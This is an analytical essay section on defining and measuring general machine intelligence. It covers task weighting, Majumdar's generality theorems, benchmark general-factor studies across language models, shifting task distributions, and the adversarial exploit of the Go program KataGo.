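A machine might do all office work better than people but forget each evening what it learned that day. It would meet the Charter's definition if office work made up most of the economy. It would fall short of Hendrycks and colleagues' standard, a well-educated adult, because storing long-term memories is one of their ten abilities. Its score on Chollet's measure would depend on how much practice it needed each morning.

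### Is this like choosing a reference machine?

Mathematics doesn't settle how to weight real-world tasks, just as it doesn't settle which programming language a universal intelligence measure should use. Someone who wants a particular winner can often find weights that produce it. The wording of the task list can also affect the result, as the choice of programming language can. If every item counts equally, splitting "prepare the accounts" into ten smaller items makes the same work count ten times as much.

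But real tasks often have prices, which largely remove this problem, because the ten parts of a job together cost about as much as the whole. Researchers can also sample real tasks. An employer could draw 1,500 tasks at random from last year's records, and if a system failed on 4% of them, its failure rate over the whole year's work would probably be between 3% and 5%. No such records exist for computable environments, so Legg and Veness could sample them only after choosing a programming language in which to write random programs.

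People can also argue about how to weight real-world tasks, sometimes with evidence. Legg and Hutter's formula allows Hibbard's machine to give chess half of the total weight. A labour economist would find that weight hard to justify for real-world tasks, because few people play chess for a living. Evidence can't settle every dispute, and the value of unpaid care is a hard case. But each side can calculate the scores with its own weights, and if the same system leads both times, they can agree on which system is ahead without agreeing on the weights.

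### When the weights don't matter

A system that does better than another on every task leads under any weighting. To see why, subtract one score from the other:

S(A) − S(B) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Here d₁ is A's lead on task 1, and so on. Weights are never negative, so if every lead is positive, the total is positive too. But if B leads on even one task, a distribution with enough weight on that task puts B ahead. Majumdar uses the same arithmetic to show that the lowest score any distribution can give a single system is its score on its worst task.

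A superintelligent machine may still trail people on a few exceptional tasks. Suppose it leads people by at least a on ordinary tasks and trails them by at most b on the exceptions. It is ahead overall as long as the exceptions have less than a/(a + b) of the total weight, which is a quarter if a is 0.2 and b is 0.6. In that case, people can disagree about the weight of every task and still agree that the machine is ahead, provided they all give the exceptions less than a quarter of the total.

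The rule works only if the list is detailed enough. A score for "accounting" averages over many jobs, so a machine that leads overall may still be worse than a person at checking the stock in a warehouse. A firm that mainly needs stock checks could reasonably prefer the person. The scoring matters too. If one customer cares about accuracy and another about speed, they are bound to agree that the machine is ahead only if it leads in both.

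### How small a change can reverse the verdict?

Majumdar treats generality as something a system either has or lacks. Among other requirements, a general system must reach a set standard on all but a permitted fraction of tasks. He proves that whether a system meets this requirement depends on the distribution over tasks. His proof takes one task the system does well and one it does badly, and puts all the weight first on one and then on the other. A single task is a strange test of generality, but the conclusion also holds for broad distributions if they differ enough in how much weight they give to the tasks the system fails.

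Majumdar then argues that generality is fragile because "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can destroy it, but this is true only if the system already fails exactly as often as the standard permits. Suppose the standard permits failure on 5% of tasks, measured by weight, and a system fails on 4%. If half a percentage point of weight moves from tasks it can do to tasks it can't, it fails on 4.5% and still qualifies. It stops qualifying only when more than one percentage point has moved. For a system that fails on 0.1%, the tasks it fails would have to become about fifty times as common. Majumdar's theorem assumes a shift larger than the permitted failure rate, which is more than 5% in this example, but his corollary about arbitrarily small shifts drops that assumption.

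His theorem on robustness has a similar flaw. According to the theorem, a system isn't robust if some disturbance, such as rewording the questions, makes it noticeably worse on any share of tasks, however small. But his definition of robustness allows some failures. If it allows them on 5% of tasks and rewording harms the system on 1%, the system is robust by his definition.

Majumdar also claims that no finite set of trials can establish whether a system qualifies under every possible distribution. This is true in practice for a system very near the 5% limit, because no realistic sample is large enough to distinguish a failure rate of 4.99% from one of 5.01%. Random sampling works well further from the limit. Majumdar's proof relies on the chance that a sample will miss the tasks a system fails, but if those tasks have more than 5% of the weight, 100 random trials have less than a 0.6% chance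 of missing them all.

One percentage point can still be a small margin. For a service that handles a million requests a day, that is 10,000 requests, which one new group of customers might add.

Comparisons between two systems are more stable. If scores run from 0 to 1, moving 1% of the weight between tasks changes the gap between two systems by at most 0.02, so moving less than 5% cannot erase a lead of 0.10. By contrast, changing the reference machine reversed the ranking of agents C and D, even though no program length changed by more than seven bits.

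### Do scores on different tasks rise together?

The weights matter less often if a system that leads on one task usually leads on others. Psychologists found more than a century ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for this pattern in 591 language models and 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, history, ethics and common sense. Every pair of tests was positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

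Researchers usually summarise such data with factor analysis or principal component analysis. Both methods find, roughly, the one number per system that best accounts for the variation in scores across all the tests. If 12 tests were unrelated, that number would account for about a twelfth of the variation. In Ilić and Gignac's data it accounted for 66%, compared with 40% to 50% in typical human studies.

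Studies from 2026 report similar or higher figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses ten widely used benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyses twelve, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks that need software tools. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers six areas of creativity, and Krakauer's main set covers knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They found less than a quarter of the possible scores, so they measured the common component on smaller subsets of models and benchmarks with no missing scores.

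| Study | Models | Tests | Variation that one number accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78% to 90% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the methods differ and a small set of tests tends to give a higher percentage. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) also found that a few dimensions explain most of the differences between models on standard benchmarks.

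The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of general capability. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one component captures about half the variation in the data behind the index, a lower figure than in the other studies. But the typical correlation between two of the benchmarks is again 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

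When correlations are this high, the choice of tests has little effect on the ranking of a varied group of models. Suppose two people each average six tests, with no test in common, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.73. Their averages then have a correlation of about 0.94. Zhu's results suggest that this also holds for benchmarks that imitate paid work. These economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another, and they didn't form a separate factor. When Zhu held back one economic benchmark at a time, a plain average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation in its scores. Using three factors raised this to 81%, but with another type of prediction method, three factors did worse than the plain average.

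Close rivals are harder to rank. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks to predict its other published scores, with a typical error of about four points. Two leading models can easily differ by less than that.

### Why might they rise together?

One reason is that these studies mix old and new models. A model from 2020 is worse than one from 2025 at almost everything, so almost any two tests will rank them in the same order. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the general factor. Removing the time trend reduced the share of the tests' common variation that the factor explains from 74.5% to 59.6%, although with 96 models the fall could be due to chance. Krakauer's figure fell from 90% to 77%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) studied open models and removed the effect of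 their size instead. According to Zhu, this lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. A common factor remains, but it is probably weaker among models of the same age, which are the ones a buyer compares.

Krakauer argues that the general factor is already breaking up as models specialise. On four tests, its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, though the later figure rests on only four models. He also reports that after he removed the factor, seven of the ten correlations between his five tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is weak evidence of trade-offs, because when five tests contribute about equally to a factor, removing it leaves remainders that sum to roughly zero for each model, so their average correlation has to be about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

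The models also have much in common. They learn from overlapping collections of internet text, as Krakauer notes, and laboratories train them with known benchmarks in mind. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 open models, many of which are modified copies of a few originals. Information about who submitted a model explained about 9% of the variation in scores, more than its architecture did.

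Training on the test itself makes scores even less informative about other tasks. Majumdar gives a standard limit on the expected gap between a system's average score on n practice tasks and its expected score on new tasks from the same distribution. The limit is √(2I/n), where I measures how much information the system has absorbed about the practice tasks. With 1,000 tasks and about 7 bits of information, the limit is 0.1. If the system has memorised the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the limit is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

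Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But in the deep world, a model that leads on the tests should also lead on tasks that aren't on anyone's list, while in the contingent world it would have no particular advantage on those tasks until its developers worked on them.

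The evidence doesn't decide between the two. Epoch AI found a weaker second component that it named "Claudiness", because models from Anthropic's Claude family scored highest on it. These models were relatively good at operating computers and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents and slightly supports the contingent view. A better test would be a benchmark for an unusual skill that no model has practised, but outsiders don't know which skills those are.

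### What a common factor can hide

A general factor can only reflect the tests that researchers include. Ilić and Gignac included no tests of spatial ability, which they acknowledge may have inflated their result. Zhu excluded the only image benchmark from the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. Both studies cover tasks a language model can do on a computer, so they don't show whether the same factor would extend to nursing or driving. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would affect the scores available for analysis.

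Even the number of factors is in dispute. Kearns describes an early study by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors across 29 models and called them reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Zhu cites another, by Maimon and colleagues, that found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to tests that aren't diverse enough. Zhu points out that the number also depends on the statistical rule for deciding when to stop counting factors.

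Benchmark scores can be strongly correlated even when some skills trade off against each other. Hardy and colleagues found a general factor as well as separate factors for individual benchmarks, and report that as models grow, gains on one benchmark can accompany losses on another. A buyer who needs only one skill should therefore look at the score for that skill.

The largest gap in this evidence is that a correlation between two tests shows whether the same models do well on both, but not how they compare with people. Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 30 on a driving test and 70, 80 and 90 on a law exam, which is a perfect correlation. If people average 95 on the driving test and 65 on the law exam, all three models are far behind people in driving but ahead in law. The models would therefore come out ahead on a list made up mostly of law exams, but behind on one made up mostly of driving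 tests.

Actual profiles are uneven in this way. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in 2025, they gave it full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy but do little better than guess at graduate-level science questions, while many language models have struggled with the puzzles and done well on the questions. So the choice of tasks can decide whether a machine is ahead of people, even where it hardly affects how machines rank against each other.

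### Tasks that change after someone has set the weights

A distribution of tasks that is accurate today may be out of date next year. Benchmarks lose their value when the best systems all score near the maximum, and Zhu cites a study by Akhtar and colleagues in which nearly half of sixty benchmarks had reached that point. Researchers replace them with harder ones, so a general factor from 2023 and one from 2026 summarise different tests. Goldfeder and colleagues raise a related objection to the Charter's definition, which is that checking it would require testing systems on an ever-growing set of tasks.

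Automation changes the weights of tasks if those weights depend on prices. Suppose a town spends equal amounts on bookkeeping and nursing, and a machine outperforms people only at bookkeeping. The machine leads on half of the economically valuable work. If competition cuts the price of bookkeeping by 90% and people buy the same amount, bookkeeping falls to about 9% of spending. The machine now leads on only 9% of the work, though it is no worse than before. An evaluator could avoid this by keeping the prices from before the machine arrived, but those become less relevant as new kinds of work appear.

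A measure of learning deals with new tasks better than a measure of existing skill, because it already scores systems on how they handle unfamiliar ones. But it still needs a sample of tasks. A system that learns new board games quickly may be slow to learn new laboratory techniques, and its results on games wouldn't show that.

Opponents deliberately change the distribution of tasks. Suppose a bank's system stops every kind of fraud except a few that make up 4% of attempts. Fraudsters who notice will shift as many of their attempts as they can to those kinds, and the system's score will fall towards its score on its worst task. The system's average score on last year's attempts is then a poor guide to the bank's losses next year.

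This happened to KataGo, a Go program that normally beats the best professionals. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a version of it by slowly encircling a group of its stones while playing moves elsewhere on the board. Most human players would have noticed the threat. Researchers later trained Go programs to resist this attack, with some success, but newly trained attacking programs found other ways to win. Opponents have to find such a weakness before they can use it, and Pelrine learned this one from an attacking program that had played more than a million games against KataGo.
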